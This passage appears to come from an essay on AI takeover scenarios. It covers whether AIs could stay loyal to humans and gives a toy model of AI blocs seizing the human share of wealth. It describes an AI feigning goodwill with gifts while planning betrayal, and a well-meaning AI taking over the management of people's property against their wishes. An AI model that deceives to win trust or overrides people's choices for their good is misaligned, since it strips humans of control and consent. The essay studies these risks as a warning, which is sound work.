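Humans' allies in an AI-dominated order would be AIs that took their side without being paid to. Assadi told Filan that developers could already give a model something like a love of humans, and cited Claude as an example. Filan answered that Claude is little evidence about models from other companies. Assadi expects only early models to have this love, because he thinks values will drift later. Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic. They think training may make a weak AI talk and act like an honourable person, but expect this to fail once the AI becomes much more intelligent.

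*Consider granting AIs freedom*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that AIs could demonstrate their goodwill by giving income to humans. The income would help humans, but it would be weak evidence of loyalty, because an AI that planned to turn on them later could make the same gift while it still needed their trust.

Humans might not need most AIs to care about them. Suppose one of the ten blocs sided with humans. The other nine own 81 units in total and would gain 10 by seizing the human share. If the friendly bloc could make them lose more than 10 in the fight, or about an eighth of what they own, they would lose more than they gained. A few strong allies could therefore protect humans better than many weak ones. But the friendly bloc would have to be willing to bear losses too, and the others would have to know this in advance.

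Goodwill also has to include respect for what humans want, and the well-meaning supporters of allotment lacked that respect for the people they meant to help. An AI that cared about humans might likewise decide that they would be healthier and happier if it managed their property. Sampson and Patawa, the Umatilla landowners who begged not to receive deeds, could explain the danger but had no power to refuse them. Humans would need the power to refuse even their own advocates and allies, and a court that would enforce that refusal against an AI acting for their good.
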